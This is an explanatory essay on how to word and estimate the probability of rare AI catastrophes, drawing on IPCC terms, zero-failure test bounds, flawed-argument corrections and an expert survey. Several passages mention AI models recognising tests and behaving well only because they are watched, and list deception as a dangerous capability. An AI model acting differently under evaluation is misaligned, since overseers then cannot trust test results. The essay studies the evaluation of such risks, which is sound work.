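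People who write about AI safety have no agreed scale. In *AIS terminology proposal*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Egg Syntax (2024) suggested that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in writing for the public. Egg Syntax suspects that most people who disagree with researchers about AI risk are honestly confused, so clearer language would help them. The IPCC's terms have been used for about thirty years in a controversial field, and adopting them would save AI researchers from inventing another scale.

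Egg Syntax thinks the strongest objection to using the IPCC's terms is that AI researchers sometimes need to express more extreme probabilities than the terms allow. "Virtually certain" covers 99–100%, for example, so there is no separate term for 99.99%. Egg Syntax replies that writers should probably use numbers in such cases anyway, and the findings on "rare" support this. A bigger problem is that most readers misunderstand the IPCC's terms even with the definitions available. The proposal would usefully make writers more consistent with each other, but readers would benefit only if writers gave the numerical range in the sentence each time they used a term. The proposal also covers only probability, so writers would still need a way to rate their evidence.

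### How language models interpret the words

Companies and their readers increasingly use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to draft and summarise reports. If a model uses "unlikely" for a different probability than its readers do, it can change the meaning of a risk statement without changing any facts.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions of probability. They asked each question ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged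 51% for the models and 37% for people.

People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' to about 96. The models were therefore roughly 5 to 6 points higher per word, on average. The gap may be slightly larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues call that difference only suggestive.

If a model writes "unlikely" when its own estimate is 20%, a reader who takes the word to mean 15% will underestimate the risk. This assumes that the model uses words consistently with the numbers it assigns to them. To check, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25 points, the error they would have had by answering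 50 every time.

Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but didn't bring their answers closer to people's. It also caused odd failures. When gpt-oss-20b, a small model, had to explain its number for "almost certain", it sometimes estimated how likely anyone was to type the question, and once answered 1%.

An earlier group of models showed a larger gap. *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI as it does* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes a study in which a model might use "likely" for an 80% probability while a human reader assumes about 65%. *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article by Ballon from the institute where Kejriwal works, reports that the models' numbers differed significantly from people's for 13 of the study's 17 phrases. GPT-4's numbers were sometimes further from people's than those of the older GPT-3.5. The two studies used different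 models, prompts and human answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both found that models tend to give "likely" a higher number than people do.

Whether a model judges a claim to be true can also affect how it interprets words that express probability. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when they judged the statement it described to be true. People do this too, but less. A model that summarises a report on AI catastrophes could therefore understate a stated probability because it judges the scenario implausible. The simplest precaution is to have the model copy every probability and evidence rating unchanged, and to have a person check the copies.

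### A test that a writer can run

A writer can test how readers understand a risk statement by asking them to give the probability as a number and rate the strength of the evidence, then comparing their answers with what the writer meant. The writer should record the intended answers first to avoid adjusting them afterwards. The readers should resemble the people who will use the statement, such as hospital managers, and shouldn't have worked on the report.

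Suppose the statement is: "There is about a 6% probability that the model has the hidden problem. The evidence for this estimate is weak, because the model may have recognised the test." With the text in front of them, readers answer three questions:

1. According to the statement, how probable is it that the model has the problem? (Readers can give a percentage or "1 in …", which makes very small probabilities easier to express.)
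2. According to the statement, how good is the evidence for that estimate: very weak, weak, moderate or strong?
3. What probability would you give yourself?

The third question distinguishes misunderstanding from disagreement, which the eye-protection trials could not do. A reader who answers 6% to the first question and 20% to the third understands the statement but doesn't believe it. Half the readers should get the evidence question before the probability question, in case answering one affects the answer to the other.

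| Reader's answers to questions 1 and 2 | Possible reason | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, weak | The reader understood the statement | None |
| 1%, weak | The reader took "weak evidence" to mean little sign of a problem | Replace "the evidence is weak" with "we have run only one kind of test" |
| 40%, weak | The reader added the doubt about the evidence to the probability | Say how far the doubt could move the estimate |
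| 6%, strong | The reader missed the second sentence, or assumed that an exact figure needs good data | Put the evidence rating next to the number |

To test whether readers mix up the two quantities, the writer can prepare a second version that changes only the evidence rating, from "weak" to "strong", and the reason given for it. Each reader sees one version, chosen at random. If the two groups answer the first question differently, readers are treating strength of evidence as probability. To test for the opposite mistake, the writer can change only the probability, or replace "a 6% probability" with "very unlikely", and compare the answers about evidence.

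The writer should look at individual answers as well as averages. Earlier studies found that people disagreed about "possible", with some taking it to mean almost 0% and others almost 50%, so the average describes neither group well. A language model can't replace human readers in this test, because models gave "possible" a probability 14 percentage points higher than people did.

Twenty readers are enough to reveal common mistakes. If 14% of the intended audience would misread a statement in a particular way, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the twenty will do so. But to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.27 standard deviations in the first eye-protection trial, a writer would need about 215 readers for each version. If a test with twenty readers finds no difference between the versions, it rules out only a large effect.

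Many people will see only a summary of the report, so the writer should also ask a colleague and a language model to each summarise the statement in one sentence, then ask readers of those summaries the same questions.

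## Estimating a rare, severe outcome from thin evidence

For a rare, severe outcome, a writer may have only a rating such as "weak evidence". Weak evidence doesn't imply a low probability, so even a rough calculation is a better basis for an estimate than the rating. The writer can calculate the highest rate that is still plausible after tests in which the outcome never occurred, correct an estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, or average models that disagree. All of these methods need guesses, but readers can see the guesses and replace them with their own.

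### The rule of three

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and it never causes the harm. If the harm has probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a completely clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

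*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no cases of a particular complication among more than 30 patients.

The figures below come from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems.

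| Clean runs | Highest rate they leave open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |
| About 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

If a severe outcome never occurs in 300 test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without the outcome. The 95% is a classical confidence level, so it is the probability that the rate is below the bound only for someone who began by thinking every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Few people would think that about a catastrophe.

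The bound applies to a single run, but a released model may run billions of times. If people will use it *N* times, the catastrophe rate per run must be below 0.01/*N* to keep the chance of even one catastrophe below 1%. Showing this would take about 300 × *N* clean runs, or 300 times as many runs as all its users will ever make. Clean runs alone therefore can't show that a widely used model is safe from a catastrophe that any single use could cause.

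### An upper bound is not an estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. The new one caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's rate, twelve times the old rate, although nothing in the data suggests that the new agent is worse.

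Winkler and colleagues started from a prior with an average of 0.15% and put the chance that the next patient will react at 0.022%. They gave the prior only as much weight as 28 patients' results. A prior with the same average and the weight of 5,000 patients would give about 0.145%. With no reactions on record, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, as it does whenever evidence is thin.

Treating the bound as an estimate can even make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-alarm rate. At that rate, the probability that Casey had the disorder was 1.8%, but at the researchers' best estimate, 1 in 14,000, it was 5.3%. An AI company could make the same mistake with a test that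 has never raised a false alarm. If it assumed that the false-alarm rate was as high as the upper bound, a model that failed the test would look safer than it probably was.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance uses 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trial participants, to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in the trials and doctors reported only later. This makes some of those side effects look more common than they are.

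### Why real tests support a weaker bound

The rule assumes that testers would notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no adverse effects to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. If graders catch a share *d* of harmful runs, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). With 300 runs and graders who miss half the harmful runs, the bound is 2%.

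Similar runs also provide less evidence than independent ones. Testers often write a few prompts and generate many variations of each. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per prompt and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. With 12 original prompts, 25 variations of each and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. The bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%, though Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate.

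Testers can also get a clean record by restarting the count after each failure. If the true failure rate is 1%, 300 runs in a row come out clean only 5% of the time. But a developer who changes something after each failure and starts over will eventually get 300 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average, even if none of the changes helped. The final 300 runs look the same in a report whether they were the first attempt or followed several restarts.

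*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run will fail in a way nobody has seen before. The bound stays valid however often testers look at the results and whenever they stop, and it suits developers who fix each kind of failure as they find it. In a test on records of coding agents with 538 kinds of failure, the bound fell below 10% after an average of 3,045 sessions. It covers how often new failures occur, not how severe they are, so the remaining chance of up to 10% could still include a catastrophic failure.

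The most serious weakness is that tests may not resemble real use. If the harm follows only from a kind of request that the testers never tried, they will see a clean record however common that request is among users. As Kaur points out, a clean record then puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use, unless the testers can justify an assumption that links test results to real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two public safety tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, however, so the comparison can't show how well the tests represent attackers.

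A partial remedy is to limit how much requests in use can differ from those in testing. If no kind of request is more than *B* times as common in use as in testing, the rate in use is at most *B* times the rate in testing, and the bound becomes 3*B*/*n*. With 300 clean runs and *B* = 10, it is 10%. Li and colleagues' method also needs a known limit like this. Testers choose the tests, so they can sometimes supply one, but nobody knows in advance what users will ask. If a model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, the rate in testing no longer limits the rate in use.

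### Getting more from each test

Some methods use more information from a test run than whether it failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, even when the chance is tiny. It then measures how the highest of these chances rises with the number of queries, and extends the trend to a larger number. Its experiments covered use at up to a thousand times the scale of testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) checked a similar forecast by splitting 7,725 harmful queries, most of them rewordings of one another, into a test set of 30% and a "use" set of 70%. The forecast from the test set matched the results in the use set well. But both sets came from the same pool, and the 2025 paper did not study what happens when users ask different things from testers.

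Proof can replace part of the sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses software tools to prove that a program works on most inputs, so testers sample only the rest. If the unproved inputs account for a share *w* of use, the number of clean runs needed to bound the failure rate at *p* falls from 3/*p* to about 3*w*/*p*. With *w* = 0.1%, a bound of 1 in a billion takes 3 million runs instead of 3 billion. This works when somebody can write down exactly what counts as a failure, which is much easier for a sorting program than for a model that advises doctors.

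A skilled attempt to provoke the harm can also provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts. In an example with invented rates, Kaur supposes that a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A routine test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match that, if a dangerous model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. The 90% figure needs evidence of its own, and Kaur recommends measuring it on a model known to have the dangerous ability.

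### Allowing for a flawed argument

People usually estimate the chance of a catastrophe with an argument, because they have no long record to count. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate holds only if the argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an AI company argues that its model is too limited to cause a catastrophe and puts the risk at one in a million. An outside reader thinks the argument is 99% likely to be sound, and that the risk is 1% if it isn't. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the company refined its calculation and lowered its figure to one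 in a trillion, the reader's estimate would barely change.

There is no exact way to find the chance that an argument is flawed, but known errors in science and medicine give some starting points. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny of the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. In physics, American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials.

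A safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk of creating "strange matter" that would consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in its argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw would be about 0.3%. Part of the argument was that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar natural collisions. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers pointed out that this evidence was weaker than it seemed, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this flaw and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion per year, which is lower than the report's limit.

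*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had analysed the danger from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small is almost no guide to the total risk, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger.

The hardest input to estimate is the risk if the argument fails. It is roughly the probability the reader would have given without the argument, so it is close to a prior. The table shows the total risk for the company's one-in-a-million estimate under different guesses.

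| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.01% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The totals differ by a factor of about 9,000, so the formula can't settle a dispute between people with different priors, but it can show them where they disagree. Anyone who accepts the company's figure as it stands must think that a flaw in the argument is very unlikely, or that the risk would be tiny even without the argument.

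Extra uncertainty could lower an estimated risk of 40% as easily as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a million, almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value. If the risk in a report is one in a billion and their method would raise it to one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

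A second argument helps if it can fail only for different reasons than the first. If the company had two independent arguments, each 99% likely to be sound, both would fail 1 time in 10,000, and the total risk would drop to about 1 in 500,000. If both relied on the same tests, they might fail together. *R-BED* gives the general limits for two safeguards when nobody knows how their failures are related. If each fails 1% of the time, both fail between 0% and 1% of the time. A writer who multiplies the two to get 1 in 10,000 is assuming independence and has to justify it.

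### Averaging models that disagree

Suppose one model of an AI catastrophe gives a probability of 0.01% and another gives 2%, and an analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is about 1.0%, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.14%, a sevenfold difference.

If one of the two models is right and the analyst considers each equally likely, the probability is 1.0%, because the model that gives 2% contributes 1 percentage point on its own. The flawed-argument formula is also an arithmetic mean, but with unequal weights. A geometric mean with the same weights would give 1.1 in a million in the earlier example, which almost ignores the possible flaw.

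People still argue about this. The best-known dispute concerns *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay by the health economist Froolow. Froolow entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The essay uses a model by the researcher Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six steps. One is that systems that do what people intend are much harder to build than systems that don't, and another is that a system seeking power gains enough to disempower humanity. Froolow asked 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk, for the probability of each step given the ones before it. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

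| Way of combining the answers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average of people's direct estimates of the whole risk | 23.2% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 results | 1.6% |

The simulation often gives low results because no step can make up for an improbable one. If one step has a 10% probability, the result is at most 10%, even if every other step is certain. About half of the simulated results were below 3%. Froolow gave 1.6% as the headline figure and concluded that "we probably live in a low-risk world".

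Commenters objected that Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% couldn't be the probability of catastrophe. By his own results, there was a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%, which alone contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%. Another commenter, who worked at the foundation behind the Future Fund, imagined a bet that paid $80 for a win and cost $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning was equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of those chances is 25%, so the bet makes $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, and somebody who used it would turn down a good bet.

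These objections are right for anyone who has to act on the probability. The geometric mean is better used to pool forecasts from people who have similar evidence but make different errors, and several commenters accepted it for that purpose. One of them suggested pooling people's answers to each step with the geometric mean of the odds, then using the arithmetic mean for everything after that. Froolow replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread of the results, because a plan for a 10% risk may not suit a world where the risk is 1% or one where it is 50%. That is a good reason to find out which world we are in, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right probability to bet on.

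Two other choices affected the result as much as the choice of average did. When Froolow dropped the most extreme answers, the geometric figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very low answers produced much of the drop. Taking the estimate for each step from a different person also assumes that the steps are unrelated. In the contest version of the essay, Froolow admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when they are related.

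The estimate also depends on the number of steps in the model. Someone who knows nothing and gives each step a 50% chance gets 1.6% for a chain of six steps and 12.5% for a chain of three. Carlsmith's model has only one route to catastrophe, and each further route would add to the total. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a similar point about a model in which humanity has several layers of protection. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers are related, a person with no information should give disaster a higher probability than first seems right. An analyst should therefore average over models with different structures as well as over different numbers in one model.

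### Sea level: an omitted tail

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise between 18 and 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The range left out future rapid changes in how ice sheets flow, because scientists didn't understand them well enough to model them. The report disclosed this omission and said that larger rises could not be excluded. But anyone who saw only the range could easily mistake 59 centimetres, the highest rise the models covered, for the worst case.

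The 2021 report handled this differently. For very high emissions, it gave a "likely" range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres of sea level rise by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets.

This was an improvement, since a planner now knows how large the unmodelled rise might be. But "low confidence" gives no probability for it. The "likely" range limits the chance of a rise above 1.01 metres to at most 34%, or 17% if a rise above the range is as likely as one below it.

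A planner who needs a number can use the flawed-argument formula, with the standard ice models as the argument. If the planner thinks there is a 10% chance that the models miss a rapid collapse of the ice, a 20% chance of reaching 2 metres if they do, and a 0.1% chance if they don't, the total is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 2%. Varying the chance that the models miss a collapse from 1% to 20% changes the total from 0.3% to 4%. These inputs are invented, and a glaciologist would choose better ones, but even a range this wide is more useful for designing a flood barrier than "low confidence".

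When an AI company adds up only the risks it has tested for, the total looks like an estimate of the whole risk, even though the risks it left out may make up the largest part.

### What the lowest bands hide

Suppose the company now has to put its figure into a probability band. The IPCC's lowest band runs from 0% to 1%, and the lowest band used by US intelligence agencies runs from 1% to 5%. The table combines probabilities from the examples above with an imagined catastrophe that would kill a million people.

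| Estimate | Probability | Average number of deaths | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's argument at face value | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0–1% |
| Allowing for a flaw | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0–1% |
| Geometric mean of two models | 0.14% | 1,400 | 0–1% |
| Arithmetic mean of two models | 1.0% | 10,000 | Borderline |
| Top of the next band | 5% | 50,000 | 1–5% |

The reader who allowed for a flaw raised the risk estimate a hundredfold, but it stayed in the same band. A company could strengthen or ruin its safety case and still describe the risk with the same word. The 1–5% band is narrower in proportion, but the fivefold difference between its ends still matters when the harm is this large.

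Probability bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, would show these changes. They would also match the precision analysts can achieve, since few can defend an estimate of 0.2% over one of 0.3%.

### "Cannot be ruled out"

The opposite error is to treat a statement that something is possible as an estimate of its probability. "A catastrophe cannot be ruled out" is true whether the probability is 5%, one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰. It stays true after any number *n* of clean tests, because the upper bound given by the rule of three, 3/*n*, never reaches zero. The phrase could be said of almost any outcome unless it comes with the size of that outcome and the reason for the doubt. The IPCC gave both when it said that a large rise in sea level could not be ruled out, so its warning was fair.

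The flawed-argument formula can mislead in the same way if used carelessly. Someone could assign a new calendar app a 1% chance that the argument for its safety is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, and get a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. But companies have released far more than 100,000 ordinary programs without a catastrophe, so the rule of three puts the risk for such a program below 3 in 100,000. A higher figure for an AI model has to rest on something that makes the model unlike ordinary software, such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

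Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that a large enough imagined disaster would justify stopping anything, however tiny its probability. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer works only if those claims are sound, and the same 42 survey answers produced estimates from 1.6% to 23%. However, even 1.6% is far above the range where the objection applies.

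## Choosing between one probability, a range and no number

An analyst who has estimated a rare, severe risk can publish a single probability, a range, several ranges that each have their own confidence rating, or no number. A recent survey of experts on AI risk is a good test case because the same result reads very differently in each format.

### The MIT survey

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause by late 2030. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the survey as a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so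 the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, then assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. A harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told them to use the highest level that applied.

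| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe, no new safeguards | 95% interval for the average | Average with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Races between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

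The interval shows how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. The experts' own answers varied much more. About 120 of them listed dangerous capabilities as an area they knew. If all of them answered, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of roughly 25 percentage points. With an average of 21.5%, some experts must have answered around 50% or higher, while many others were probably far below the average. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

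### One probability

In the first format, the result for dangerous capabilities is "Specialists put the probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 21.5% on average, if nobody adds safeguards."

A single probability is easy to use. For a catastrophe that costs $100 billion, cutting the probability from 21.5% to 12% reduces the expected loss by about $9.5 billion, which a government can compare with the price of the safeguards. Other people can also score a probability once the outcome is known, which they can't do with a phrase such as "a serious possibility". The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who said 21.5% would score 0.05 if there were no catastrophe and 0.62 if there were one.

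The blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to single events, such as people landing on Mars before 2050 or AI destroying humanity this century, against the objection that probabilities only make sense for events that repeat, such as coin tosses. Forecasts of single events can be informative. In December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. That is only one success, and wars are much more common than AI catastrophes, but the rising number gave readers more to act on than "a distinct possibility" would have.

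On the Bayesian view, a probability already reflects the strength of the evidence. Someone with weak evidence for a catastrophe will have stayed close to their prior, so a reader who lowers that person's probability because the evidence is weak counts the weakness twice.

The best reply is that the same new evidence can change equal probabilities by different amounts, as it did for the two bent coins. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a serious AI incident next month at 10%, based on 100 incidents in 1,000 months of use. Another guesses 10%, and gives that guess as much weight as a record of one incident in ten months. If an incident then happens, the first analyst's estimate rises to 10.1% and the second's to 18%.

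A Bayesian can answer that the analysts' probabilities differed even before the incident, when the first would have put the chance of incidents in both of the next two months at 1.0% and the second at 1.8%. That is correct, but the strength of the evidence shows up in an analyst's full set of probabilities, and each analyst has published only one. The simplest remedy is to state how far the number could move, for example: "10%, but another month of data could take it to 18%." Rounding the number or replacing it with "fairly unlikely" is a poor substitute, because it discards part of the estimate without telling readers why.

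A single number can also leave unclear which event it refers to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people use "P(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, for human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating it. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of leading AI companies have given figures of about 10–25%. As of March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. These figures can be compared only if they refer to the same event and the same period.

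The MIT figure has the same problem. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic, and the loss is much easier to imagine. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, and Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap between those estimates and theirs to their own more lenient definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", and mentioned the $100 billion threshold only further down. MIT's own chart notes in *Delphi findings* also change the meaning of the figures by describing them as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", as if about a fifth of them expected a catastrophe and the rest didn't.

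Readers are also tempted to combine single numbers. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against such calculations because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone build a biological weapon fits both of the top two categories.

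### No number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that such forecasts may be useful to academics and companies. But they argue that a government that restricts what people can do, for instance by limiting the release of AI models, must give those people reasons they can examine, and that a probability is not a reason. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability.

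The inductive way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn anything from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

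The deductive way is to calculate the probability from a theory, which works for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. There is no comparable theory of technology and government. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation a human-level AI would need, but their assumptions are much shakier than those in the asteroid model, and their results don't address loss of control.

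That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork. They point to a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero.

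Defenders of these estimates have an answer to each objection. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, since no past case matches a new one exactly. A poor match can still give a starting point, as long as the forecaster says how poor it is. Asteroid risk is easy to calculate, but governments also have to plan for nuclear war, with hardly any record and no reliable theory to go on.

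The spread of subjective estimates is a serious problem for anyone who wants one right answer, but it also gives a minister reason not to rely on any one forecaster. Numbers let people who disagree work out in advance what would change their minds and how much it could narrow their disagreement. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1 in a million and another at 10%, and they discuss an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid for a day. If the first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, seeing one could multiply their estimate by up to 100. If the second thinks it has an 80% chance, seeing one could raise theirs to 12.5% at most.

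Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't justify a subjective estimate of a rare risk, because scoring can't detect people who exaggerate such risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

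These totals are so large partly because only 1 event in 100 has a true probability below 1%. The exaggeration would show much sooner in a record made up entirely of rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the rule of three suggests that 1% was too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's other point is harder to answer. Being good at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings, and a good record on bank failures may be just as irrelevant to AI.

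Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. The MIT study may well have this bias. Saeri and colleagues write that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. A suspected bias of this kind is a reason to lower an estimate, but it doesn't show that there should be no estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom.

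The strongest reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some view of the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader commented that such policies should also do some good if the risk is high, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. These replies seem right to the extent that officials need at least a rough range. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the average answer in a survey is a poor justification for an expensive law. The MIT figure of 21.5% is useful for deciding which risks to study first, but someone proposing to ban a type of AI model should have to explain how it would cause the harm.

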